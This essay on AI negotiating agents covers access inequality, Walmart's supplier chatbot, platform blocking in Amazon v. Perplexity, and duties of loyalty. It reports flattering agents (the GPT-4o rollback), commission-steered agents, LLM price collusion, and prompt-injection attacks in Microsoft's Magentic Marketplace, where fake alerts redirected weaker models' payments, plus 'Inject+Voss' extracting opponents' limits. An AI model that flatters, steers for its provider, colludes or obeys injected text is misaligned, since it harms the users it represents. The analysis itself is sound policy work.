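### Availability, quality and quantity

Someone can be at a disadvantage even if her agent is as clever as the other side's. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways people's access to AI agents can differ.

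Availability is whether a person can use an agent at all. They may be unable to afford one or to find one that works in their language. The other side may also refuse to deal with the agent, so one that works at one shop may not work at another. Amazon, for example, has tried to limit other companies' shopping agents on its site, while Walmart announced in October 2026 that it would let agents such as ChatGPT buy from it, as CNA's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* reports.

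American law gives companies a lot of freedom to shut agents out. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) write in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that a preliminary injunction in Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity points towards a rule that an agent needs the platform's permission as well as its user's. Under such a rule, a landlord could use his own agent while barring tenants' agents from the website where tenants have to apply. Pattison and colleagues propose the opposite presumption, that anyone entitled to use a service may use it through an agent.

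An agent's quality covers its reasoning, speed, reliability, temperament and access to tools and data. An agent can be better in some of these and worse in others. A landlord's agent that can look up every rent signed in the city might beat a cleverer agent that sees only advertised rents. Sharp and colleagues expect reasoning and tools to matter most, and point out that reasoning could become cheap while a few companies still control access to the tools.

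Quantity is the number of agents someone can run. A landlord with 4,000 flats could hold 4,000 negotiations at once, try different opening offers and learn which ones work, while each tenant negotiates once a year. Extra agents help a tenant less. Sharp and colleagues cite evidence that several modest agents can outperform one better agent, but also that similar agents soon duplicate each other's work. Twenty copies of a tenant's delegate would mostly produce the same suggestions for her one lease.

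They argue that this inequality differs from earlier digital divides because agents compete directly with each other. Someone with a slow computer is worse off than her neighbour with a fast one, but he doesn't use it to bargain against her. Wealthy people have always been able to hire better lawyers, but a good lawyer can take a limited number of cases, so firms rarely send one to argue over a small sum.

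### Large buyers and small suppliers

AI negotiators can make it worthwhile for companies to negotiate over small sums. Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues explain in *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* that around 20 per cent of Walmart's more than 100,000 suppliers had signed standard terms, often without any negotiation. Hiring more people to negotiate with these suppliers would have cost more than it brought in, so Walmart used a chatbot from a company called Pactum.

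Walmart's staff first decide what they want and which trade-offs they would accept. The chatbot then presents the options to a person at the supplier, who can make counter-offers. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, the chatbot never goes beyond what the staff have approved. It can run 2,000 negotiations at once, and this scale gives Walmart more of an advantage than its negotiating skill does.

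Walmart invited 100 suppliers to the pilot, and 89 took part. The chatbot reached agreement with 64 per cent, compared with a target of 20 per cent. Talk Business & Politics reports that Walmart saved 1.5 per cent on average and got more time to pay. In return, Walmart offered to give suppliers 30, 60 or 90 days' notice before ending a contract, rather than keep its right to end one immediately.

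This exchange may have been good for both sides, since suppliers could refuse, though some may have agreed for fear of losing a big customer. A small supplier with a 5 per cent profit margin would lose 30 per cent of its profit on the contract if it cut its price by 1.5 per cent. The pilot's results show how much Walmart gained, but not how much the notice period was worth to suppliers.

Most of the other figures come from Pactum or its clients, and they don't agree:

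- **Savings.** The average saving for Walmart is 1.5 per cent in the pilot, 3 per cent according to Pactum in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Walmart now using AI for some vendor deals*, and 7 to 10 per cent in MIT Sloan Management Review. The contracts and dates may differ.
- **Preference.** The share of suppliers who preferred the chatbot to a person is about 75 per cent in FOX Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* and 82 per cent in Pactum's *Capture savings*.
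- **Ease of use.** MIT Sloan Management Review says that 67 per cent of suppliers found the system easy to use and 83 per cent liked being able to make counter-offers. In PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot*, Pactum says that 83 per cent found it easy to use, so somebody may have mixed up the two questions.

Two of the four people who wrote up the Walmart case also worked for Walmart. The savings may still be real, but an independent study would have to ask suppliers what they gave up and promise to keep their answers from Walmart.

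Other large firms have followed, and Pactum (2026) claims more than 50 of the world's largest enterprises as users. These firms differ in how much they let the software decide. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that Walmart's AI agrees terms for restocking some frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval, while at the shipping company Maersk a person approves the final agreement. Duvo.ai, whose clients include the health-food chain Holland & Barrett, makes software that responds when suppliers propose price changes. The software calls in a human if the supplier gets angry, according to Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026).

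Smaller parties are starting to get such tools too. In 2023 an American cable company with 1,200 employees was preparing a chatbot at little risk to itself, because the developer would take its fee out of the savings. Liang and Xu mention FishBargain, an agent that haggles for individual sellers on the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu. But Mary Lacity, who helped write up the Walmart case, said in 2023 that a buyer had to be large enough to justify the cost of Pactum's system. A supplier with one contract to renew has far less business to spread that cost over.

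### What a cheap agent is worth

Pattison and colleagues argue that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that lawyers, brokers and personal assistants now give mostly to the wealthy. An agent could compare prices, challenge unfair charges and cancel subscriptions. Digital Watch's *AI chatbots begin to bargain on our behalf* reports that jobseekers already ask chatbots for scripts for salary talks.

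This argument is most convincing when nobody would otherwise act for the person. Suppose a landlord wrongly keeps 200 of a tenant's deposit. A lawyer would cost more than that, so she lets it go. A basic agent that files the right claim and wins 60 per cent of the time is worth 120 to her. The best agent on the market might win 75 per cent, adding another 30. Having the basic agent is worth four times as much to her as upgrading to the best one, partly because the law limits how much a clever opponent can achieve.

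Haggling over a price is different because the other side's agent can take away what her own agent wins. After automation, for example, the worker's fallback is 10 and she shares a surplus of 20 with her firm. The bargaining weights in this table are invented, but their order is plausible.

| Who has an agent | Worker's bargaining weight | Worker's pay |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.30 | 16 |
| Only the firm | 0.15 | 13 |
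| Both, but the firm's is better | 0.25 | 15 |

Her cheap agent raises her pay from 13 to 15, but she is still worse off than when nobody had an agent. People who are hopeful about cheap agents tend to focus on the gain, while people who worry about inequality focus on the loss. Project Deal can't show which matters more in practice, because everyone in it had an agent.

Workplace evidence gives some support to the hopeful view. Sharp and colleagues cite studies in which AI tools helped the least experienced staff most. They doubt this will hold for agents that do the whole job, because the studies covered tools that help a person do it. They also warn that people with few other sources of help will depend most on their agents, so they will suffer most when an agent performs badly or stops working.

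### A free basic agent

One remedy is to give everybody an agent. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that people are entitled to an agent good enough to be useful, even if others have better ones. The state could provide these agents itself or subsidise private ones. A single state-backed provider might lock people in and weaken competition, and a free agent could favour whoever provides it.

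A basic agent would help people who have none a lot, and a built-in check that blocked purchases over budget could prevent the worst mistakes. But it wouldn't close the gap with people who have better agents. Haiku was a competent agent in Project Deal, and it still cost its users about $2.50 an item.

The standard would also have to rise, because an agent that is good enough this year will face stronger opponents next year. A government could define the standard by results instead of naming a model. For example, it could require the basic agent to come within 5 per cent of the prices the best commercial agents get against the same opponents, and repeat the test every year.

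### Matching agents of similar ability

A marketplace could require both sides to use the same model, as in Project Deal's all-Opus markets. This removes the advantage of having a better model but doesn't guarantee an even split, since some models are better at buying than at selling, and the users' instructions, data and alternatives would still differ.

Pairing different models by general ability works less well. Liang and Xu had the strongest models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba negotiate with one another. Google's Gemini took 67 per cent of the surplus when buying and 48 per cent when selling, but Alibaba's Qwen got only 27 per cent when selling. Swapping which company's model was the seller changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. A platform that treated these models as equally able would have given some users a bad deal.

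The platform could instead run each negotiation twice, swapping the models the second time, and use the average price. By Project Deal's estimates, Opus selling to Haiku and Haiku selling to Opus would produce prices about $5 apart. The average would be within 12 cents of the price that two copies of either model would agree on. Both users would have to trust the platform with their private instructions, and the platform would need a rule for cases where only one of the two negotiations succeeds.

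Matching suits a marketplace with one operator and many small traders. It is harder to apply to a lease, because the tenant can't choose a landlord by the quality of his agent, and a landlord with the better agent has no reason to give it up.

### Telling people how good their agent is

If people don't notice that a weak agent is costing them money, they won't switch to a better one, and its developer will have little reason to improve it. Telling them could help. Revilla and Saenz advise firms to disclose that they use AI, how it works and what it does with the other side's data. That would tell a supplier that she is dealing with a machine, but not how good it is or how it compares with her own agent.

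A single quality score could mislead her, because an agent's results depend on its role and on the rules. In Liang and Xu's test of GPT-5-mini negotiating with itself, the buyer's share rose from 42 to 51 per cent when the agents could exchange numerical offers but not written messages. The same change shifted the strongest Gemini model's results in favour of sellers. A useful score would therefore have to come from negotiations like the user's own.

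Showing people what they missed might be clearer. After a sale, a service could replay the negotiation with a better model and tell the user that her lamp would probably have sold for $3 more. Someone who sells one lamp a year could then sensibly keep the cheap agent, while a small shop might upgrade.

The score should go to the user, not to the other side. A landlord who learns that a tenant's agent is weak knows he can push harder. Disclosure also doesn't help someone who knows her agent is weak but can't afford a better one.

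### Fixed prices

A fixed price leaves a better agent nothing to win by haggling, but it also prevents some worthwhile deals. In the earlier example, the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose a neutral body fixes the price at 0.5. They trade only if the buyer's value is above 0.5 and the seller's cost is below it, which happens a quarter of the time. The average gain from those trades is 1/2, so the expected gain is 1/8.

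That is 75 per cent of the gains possible in principle. The best bargaining procedure gets about 84 per cent, so giving up haggling loses surprisingly little here. Without haggling, the two sides also gain equally, whatever agents they have.

The result changes if one side sets the price. A seller with a cost of *c* does best by charging (1 + *c*)/2, halfway between his cost and the highest value the buyer could have. The total expected gain is still 1/8, but the seller now gets two-thirds of it (1/12) and the buyer gets the rest (1/24). Software may make this worse. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement between the firms.

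Fixed prices also rule out deals that trade one term for another, such as slightly lower pay in return for working from home. They suit standard goods better than jobs or leases, unless the seller offers a choice of packages.

Tenants could get both a fixed price and a good agent by negotiating as a group. Suppose an association of 400 tenants pays 200 a month for the best agent available, which costs each tenant 50 cents. The association agrees a scale of rents with the landlord, and every tenant pays the rent on that scale, whether she has an excellent agent of her own, a poor one or none. But the landlord would first have to agree to bargain with the association, and he may prefer to deal with tenants one at a time.

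## Whether the agent serves its user

A tenant who pays for the best agent available still has to ask whom it works for, because a more capable agent can also be better at serving someone else. An agent can fail its user because its provider profits from steering her, because it tells her what she wants to hear, because the other side manipulates it, or because a platform blocks it. These failures need different remedies. For example, a stronger model may be harder to trick, but that won't help the tenant if the agent's provider takes commissions from landlords.

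### Providers that profit from steering

Suppose the tenant's agent is free to use, and its provider earns a commission of 30 if she rents flat B. She would gain 100 from flat A and 80 from flat B. An agent that gave equal weight to the commission and her gain would choose B, because 80 + 30 is more than 100. She would gain 20 less than she would from flat A, and she might notice the difference.

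An agent that gave the commission a tenth of that weight would be harder to detect. It would choose the flat with the commission only when that flat was less than 3 worse for her, so no single recommendation would look wrong, but it would favor the provider in nearly every close call. An auditor could find the bias by sending the agent thousands of requests, attaching the commission to different flats at random, and counting how often it chose the flat with the commission.

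In the best-known case of such steering, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for placing its own price-comparison service at the top of search results and pushing rivals down. The EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. People using the search engine could scroll past Google's service, but someone who delegates a purchase to an agent may never see the other options.

Providers may also want their users' data. In November 2026 two Californians sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, its browser with a built-in AI assistant. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* reports their claim that Comet kept sending the company the full address of each page they visited after they had turned off its access to their browsing history. No court has ruled on the claim, and the complaint doesn't establish that Perplexity used the data for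 advertising. But browsing data can be valuable in a negotiation, since the pages a tenant reads before making an offer may show how badly she needs the flat.

### Agents that aim to please

Suppose the tenant is sure that her landlord will accept 1,450. An agent trained to win approval might praise her plan and send him a stern letter. If he then finds another tenant, the agent might tell her she was right to stand firm, and she may give it a high rating even though she has lost her flat.

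OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. It later partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Anthropic's study of Claude conversations also found that users gave high ratings to some answers that could harm them.

User ratings are an even worse way to judge delegates, because most users don't see the negotiation. In Project Deal, people represented by the weaker agent rated their deals as fair even though they got worse prices. A provider that wanted to serve its users would have to check results, for instance by comparing the rent an agent negotiated with the rents of similar flats.

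### Tricks by the other side

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues studied manipulation in a simulated market they built at Microsoft. AI assistants bought meals or building work for invented customers from AI agents representing invented businesses. Each customer wanted up to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. A purchase was worth nothing to the customer unless it included everything they wanted.

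In easy conditions, where the researchers gave the assistants the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers.

The researchers then let businesses put dishonest text in their descriptions. Some claimed fake awards, invented glowing reviews or warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Others used prompt injection, the trick that "Inject+Voss" used to extract opponents' limits in the negotiation competition. One injected message was a fake emergency alert that a rival had closed after an *E. coli* outbreak.

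Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, though a strong prompt injection sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models did much worse, and prompt injection often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business. Fake awards and reviews also won extra payments from the small models. People who use cheap or old agents may therefore be the easiest to cheat.

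Stronger models had another weakness too: they tended to accept the first offer they received. Every model chose the first of three offers at least 60 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 always did in some tests. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10 to 30 times, though in GPT-4.1's best result it was only 4.5 times (it chose the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent).

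If the three offers were equally good, taking the first cost the customer nothing, so these percentages don't show how much the habit would cost in practice. Suppose three landlords each offer the tenant a monthly rent that is equally likely to be anywhere between 1,500 and 1,700. The first offer averages 1,600, but the lowest of the three averages 1,550. An agent that always took the first would cost her an average of 600 a year, and landlords would have more reason to buy faster agents than to lower their rents.

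Another of the experiments suggests that this failure to compare hurts customers. When the researchers increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it may be capable of better results.

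These models are now old, and the simulated market was static. In a real market, businesses that lied might lose customers, but they could also keep trying new tricks until one worked. Developers can fix the agent's tendency to accept the first offer without a better model, by making it wait until a deadline and then compare all the offers received by then.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Even an honest agent that nobody can trick can't help its user on a site that blocks it. In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the service. Shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was violating the conditions they had agreed to.

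Amazon's dispute with Perplexity has tested whether Amazon can also use the law. Amazon sued in November 2025 because Perplexity's Comet can log into customers' accounts and place orders for them. It relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law that forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, had set a precedent that favoured Amazon in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). That decision lets a platform revoke another company's access even if users have shared their passwords with that company, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains.

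In March 2026 a district judge found that Amazon had strong evidence and issued the injunction mentioned earlier, which temporarily barred Comet's assistant from Amazon's site.

The Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction on 4 August. According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*, the decision depended on how Comet works. The user's browser communicates with Amazon, while Comet takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so the judges held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

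McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, emphasises that the decision covers only the meaning of "access" in computer-access law, on the facts the court had. It doesn't give people a right to send agents onto a platform. The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's article, asks where this leaves users, since Amazon might be able to sue them instead if they are the ones accessing the site.

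The Ninth Circuit left its decision in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. In the latest ruling, a federal judge trimmed the amended lawsuit but let Amazon's claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, Eslinger reported on 1 December in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026).

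Amazon still has to prove those claims. If the mobile assistant reaches Amazon through Perplexity's servers, the reasoning of the August decision might not protect the assistant. Whether an agent may lawfully shop for someone could then depend on which device that person used.

### Who should decide which agents get in

Amazon argues that an app that buys from other businesses should operate openly and let those businesses choose whether to take part, as food-delivery apps do with restaurants. It says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says the agent can't see passwords.

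Perplexity answers that people should be free to choose their own AI. It says Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and keep showing people advertisements, which agents "don't have eyeballs" to see. Two civil-liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, filed briefs supporting Perplexity. The appeals court said a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

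The comparison with food delivery is weak when an agent does only what its user could do from her own account. A delivery app sells a restaurant's meals as part of its own business, whereas Comet is more like a friend asked to place an order. Amazon's complaint about hidden agents is stronger, because a shop has trouble investigating fraud if it can't tell agents from people. But an agent that identifies itself is easier to block, so developers will have little reason to disclose their agents while platforms can refuse any agent they like.

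Pattison and colleagues, writing before the August decision, propose a bargain to solve this. Agents would have to identify themselves and prove that a user had authorised them, though they wouldn't have to identify the user on sites that people can use anonymously. In return, platforms would have to disclose what they block and why. Any restriction would have to address a concrete risk, be the mildest one that works, and do more good than harm. Platforms could restrict agents to prevent fraud or protect other people's privacy, but not to protect their own agents from competition.

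Platforms have told the researchers that an agent can generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. Under these rules, an overloaded shop could limit how often agents visit or charge them for the cost, but it couldn't ban all agents if a limit would be enough.

Pattison and colleagues argue that agents with this kind of access could reduce the power of platforms. People often stay with a platform because leaving takes effort. An agent that works across several sites could do much of that work for them, even if the platform refused to cooperate with its rivals. Agents could also detect when thousands of users share a complaint and help them raise it or leave together.

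The proposal needs a shared system of digital credentials and someone to enforce the rules. The Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer-protection agency, might already be able to act against a site that promises access but secretly hampers agents, because this could mislead customers. But it can't simply declare a general right of access. Competition law is also of limited help, because American courts generally don't require companies to aid their rivals. The remaining option is legislation. Senator Mark Warner released a draft bill on agents' access to platforms in June 2026.

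The paper is least convincing on advertising. It argues that losing advertising revenue may not justify banning agents, because people may lawfully use ad blockers. A site can survive if some of its visitors skip the adverts, but perhaps not if all of them send agents. The researchers expect agents to make small payments for content instead, which would mean users paying for things they now get free.

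The power that platforms lose could pass to the companies that own the agents. Muse belongs to Meta, itself one of the largest platforms. If people let Muse choose products for them instead of choosing on Amazon themselves, Meta will be able to influence what they buy.

### The duty of loyalty

The law has long dealt with this problem when the agent is human. Under agency law, someone who agrees to act for another person (the principal) owes that person duties of care, obedience and loyalty. Loyalty means acting for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. The agent may not take secret commissions, use the principal's confidential information for personal ends, or act for the other side without consent.

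Suppose the tenant hires a man to find her a flat, and he secretly accepts 300 from the landlord he recommends. She can generally claim the 300 from him even if the flat is good and the rent is fair. This makes the duty easier to enforce, because she only has to prove that he took the money, not that he gave her bad advice.

The duty doesn't automatically apply to software, because only a person or an organisation can owe a legal duty. A program can't agree to take on a duty or pay compensation for breaking one. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

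The company behind the program can owe the user duties, but under agency law it usually must have agreed to act on her behalf and under her control. The company can say that it only sold her a tool. The Ninth Circuit described Comet's assistant as a tool, which helped Perplexity's users get onto Amazon. Similar reasoning could make it harder for those users to hold Perplexity to a duty of loyalty, though the court didn't decide that question.

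One solution is to impose the duty directly on providers. Pattison and colleagues want agents to have such obligations to their users and to act within the authority users give them. An agent that collected training data for its developer while it shopped would break that rule. The Loyal Agents initiative, a collaboration between Stanford researchers and Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, is working on how developers could build loyalty into agents and test for it.

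To deal with the conflicts described above, a duty on providers would have to include at least:

- a ban on payments from the other side, or clear disclosure of them before the user relies on the agent
- a ban on using what the agent learns about her for anything except her own business
- her consent before the provider also acts for the other side
- access for independent auditors, since users can rarely detect steering themselves

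Flattery is harder to ban, because the user may want it. The human duties suggest a reasonable compromise, in which the agent gives honest advice and then follows the user's decision. It would tell the tenant that 1,450 is unrealistic and that she could lose the flat by offering it. If she still wanted to make the offer, the agent would send it.

A duty of loyalty would do little to prevent manipulation, since a loyal agent can still be deceived. A duty of care is more relevant, because a provider that sold an agent for negotiations, knowing that fake system messages could deceive it, would be careless even if it had no conflict of interest.

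### One supplier on both sides

A landlord and a tenant may both use agents from the same company that appear loyal. This happens more often in a concentrated market. If the two sides choose their suppliers independently, the probability that they choose the same supplier is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares.

| Suppliers' market shares | Deals with the same supplier on both sides | Deals with the largest supplier on at least one side |
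|---|---|---|
| Ten suppliers with 10% each | 10% | 19% |
| 50%, 30% and 20% | 38% | 75% |
| 70%, 20% and 10% | 54% | 91% |

The market for agents may well become concentrated. Sharp and colleagues point out that only a few large technology companies can afford to train the most advanced models. Those who control cloud computing, payment systems and major databases can also decide what an agent is able to do.

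If the same company supplies both sides' agents, it could see the whole negotiation. The tenant and the landlord may each reveal their limit only to their own agent, but the company may hold both figures. A mediator would also know both limits, but the parties would have chosen the mediator for that purpose and could ask how it used the information. With a shared supplier, they may not even know that the same company runs both agents.

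The supplier could also affect how the two sides split the gain, even by accident. Liang and Xu found that the split depended on the model, even when both sides used the same one. Suppose a company handles both sides of a million leases, each with a gain of 60 a month to split. If an update moved the average split by five percentage points in favour of landlords, each tenant would pay 3 more a month. Few would notice, but together they would lose 36 million a year.

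The company might have a reason to prefer that result. A landlord with 4,000 flats is a bigger customer than any tenant, and he can compare thousands of deals and switch suppliers if he is unhappy. A tenant with one lease can't easily tell whether her agent did well.

Concentration also makes mistakes spread further. A trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others, so a dishonest business could use it against millions of people. Sharp and colleagues note that users who reach a model through its provider's servers may also have little control over updates. A tenant who tested her agent in May might be relying on a different one in June.

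Sharing a supplier needn't harm either user if the supplier keeps the two sides apart. Law firms use internal barriers to stop lawyers for one client from seeing another's files, and a supplier could encrypt each user's instructions so that neither the other agent nor its own staff could read them. Auditors could check for bias by rerunning negotiations with the users' roles swapped, and would have to repeat the check after every major update.

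Users would also be safer if they could leave a provider. Open-weight models help somewhat, because nobody can withdraw a model that a user has already downloaded. But Sharp and colleagues point out that running it still takes computing power and expertise, which large organisations are more likely to have. Most people would benefit more from being able to move their instructions, records and stated preferences to another provider. A tenant who has spent two years teaching an agent what she cares about won't readily start again with a new one, even if she suspects the old one favours her landlord.

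## Whether AI negotiators for everyone would preserve human influence

If regulators and developers solved these problems, so that every tenant, worker and small supplier had a capable agent that worked only for them, these people would get better deals. But people in general might still lose their say over the economy, culture and the state, because firms and governments would have good agents too, and because many deals affect people who have no part in them.

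### Bargaining instead of regulation

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Seb Krier is optimistic about AI negotiators. He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The essay builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining took little effort or money. In practice, thousands of people may have to find one another, agree on terms and enforce them, so governments set one rule for everybody instead.

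Krier thinks AI agents could make bargaining easy enough to replace many such rules. In one of his examples, the agent for a family whose child has asthma charges diesel lorries a fee to use the street. Each lorry's agent compares the fee with the cost of another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, all the agents on the way drop their fees at once.

Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for ARIA, describes a similar vision and claims that AI is already "collapsing" the costs of coordination. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), are more careful. They expect agents to make searching, negotiating and writing contracts much cheaper. Agents could also hurt firms that profit from customers' mistakes, such as phone companies whose customers choose the wrong contract for the calls they make.

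Better ways of matching people could also become practical. Economists have known since 1962 how to match applicants with employers so that no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got. The method requires everyone to rank all their options, and hardly anybody will rank a thousand jobs. An AI agent that knew a person's preferences could do the ranking for them.

Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether people would be better off overall and who would get the gains. They recall that the internet largely failed to eliminate price differences, though many economists had expected it to because comparing shops had become so easy.

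### A data centre and its neighbours

Suppose a data centre would gain 100 from operating, and its noise would cost the neighbours 60. If bargaining is free, the data centre will operate no matter who holds the legal right, because it gains more than the neighbours lose.

| Who holds the right | What happens | Data centre's net gain | Neighbours' net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbours can forbid the noise | The data centre pays them between 60 and 100, and operates | 0 to 40 | 0 to 40 |
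| The data centre can make noise | It operates and pays nothing | 100 | −60 |

In the bottom row, the neighbours would pay up to 60 for quiet, but the company wouldn't accept less than 100. The total gain is 40 in both rows, so they are equal if judged only on efficiency.

Now suppose that finding all the neighbours and drawing up contracts costs 50. If the neighbours hold the right, there is no deal, because these costs exceed the 40 that a deal would create. Agents that cut the costs to 5 would make the deal worthwhile and leave 35 to share. This is the improvement Krier hopes for, and the neighbours would get part of the gain.

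Krier suggests that 10,000 residents could form a coalition within moments and name a price for accepting a factory's pollution. But the factory has to pay that price only if the law lets the residents refuse. If the factory has the right to pollute, easier bargaining doesn't help them because they have nothing it needs, much like a worker whose employer can replace her.

Krier accepts that somebody has to decide who starts with which rights, and calls this "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". He would start from existing law and leave changes to democratic politics. His proposal therefore relies on people keeping control of the state, which gradual disempowerment threatens.

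Wealth matters as well. Suppose the noise is worse, and the neighbours would want at least 130 to put up with it. If the neighbours hold the right, the data centre doesn't operate, because the company would pay at most 100. If the company holds the right, the neighbours would have to pay it at least 100 to stop, so if they can raise only 70, the data centre operates. The efficient result depends on who started with the right, because people can demand more than they can afford to pay.

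The same problem affects the fee for lorries. If families on a rich street ask for 5 and families on a poor street ask for 1 because they need the cash, lorries will use the poor street, even if more children there have asthma.

Krier suggests settling some questions by equal votes instead of money, and giving people vouchers or computing credits to pay for agents. Equal votes would deal with the problem, but someone must decide which questions go to a vote, and rich parties will want that list to be short. Vouchers would give the poor neighbours a better negotiator, but not the 100 they would have to pay to stop the noise.

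### Holdouts and floods of requests

When every neighbour has to agree, each has a reason to hold out for most of the gain. Krier proposes a bargaining club. Each member privately enters the least she would accept, software turns these figures into one offer to the developer, and everyone gets the same price. He says members would gain nothing by overstating their figures.

Bargaining as a club doesn't fully prevent exaggeration or failed deals. Suppose the data centre has four neighbours, who would accept 5, 12, 20 and 23. An equal price for all of them must be at least 23, or 92 in total, which the company will pay. But the neighbour who would accept 23 could claim 25, raising the total to 100, and the company would still just about agree. If three neighbours would accept 10 and the fourth wanted 30, an equal price would cost the company 120 and the deal would fail, even though the amounts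 they would accept add up to only 60. The club could pay each member a different amount, but members would then have more reason to exaggerate. As with two parties and a mediator, no design completely avoids these problems. In a large club, though, few members could affect the price by exaggerating.

Krier would also tax people on the price they name. At 1 per cent, a homeowner who said she wouldn't sell for less than 10 million would pay 100,000 a year. This would discourage bluffing, but it would also punish an 80-year-old who truly wouldn't leave her home for 10 million. He also wants groups that block a project to compensate the wider public for what it loses. The neighbours would then have to pay to use their right to refuse, which would make that right much weaker.

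Easier communication also causes problems. Suppose 500 people are looking for work and there are 50 jobs. If each person applies for ten by hand, every employer gets 100 applications. If their agents apply for all 50, every employer gets 500, but there are still only 50 jobs. Each applicant has a reason to apply for every job whatever the others do. A commenter on Krier's essay makes the related point that some effort is useful because it shows how much a person wants something.

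Shahidi and colleagues expect websites to charge small fees to restore this signal. A fee of 2 per application would stop most of the flood of applications, but it would matter more to someone without a job than to someone looking for a better one.

### Making a whole society more competent

In *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*, Douglas (2025) argues that almost nobody wants the world to end, so if people end it themselves, it will be because they failed to understand their situation, to cooperate or to control their institutions. He thinks AI could help a society become good enough at these things to remove most of the dangers it creates for itself. Using AI this way, he suggests, may deserve even higher priority than the technical work of making AI systems follow human intentions.

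He lists several difficulties. Governments may need more power to prevent disasters, but without much better oversight by citizens, that power could lead to a stable dictatorship. Some disagreements are also real conflicts of values, which better mediation won't resolve. For example, someone with a dying parent may want AI research to go faster, even at a higher risk of catastrophe.

Readers of the post raised two good objections. One was that the tools might produce a few well-organised factions that are peaceful internally but fight one another, each wrong about something important. The other was that a description of the internet would have sounded like a huge advance in cooperation in 1980, yet the internet made some things better and others worse.

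Douglas expects current AI to do both as well, but he sees two advantages over the internet. AI's dangers are more obvious, so people may be more motivated to use the tools well, and a few companies control the most advanced AI, which could make it easier to steer. The second advantage exists only if someone can steer those companies. The worry about factions is harder to answer, because people who already trust one another will find it easiest to adopt a shared tool.

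Douglas said in 2025 that models at the level of Claude 4 might be good enough for uses in which everyone needs their own model. Models have improved a lot since then, so if he was right, the main obstacle to those uses is now adoption. He also suspects that the best version of his plan would give people some direct influence and power, as well as help with thinking and cooperating, but he is unsure how. He may be right, because the data centre's neighbours would still need a right to refuse the noise even if an excellent adviser told them exactly how much it would harm them.

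### Price-fixing without an agreement

If two landlords' AI agents agree to raise rents, the negotiation succeeds for the landlords but leaves their tenants worse off. Better bargaining tools would help these landlords as much as anyone else.

Pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without an agreement. Shahidi and colleagues cite a study by Calvano and three co-authors, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), in which simple programs learned to do this by trial and error in a simulated market, without communicating. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually raised their prices again.

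*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that agents using GPT-4 also reached high prices, though nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. GPT-4 is now an old model and the market was again a simulation, so it is uncertain how often current agents do this in real shops.

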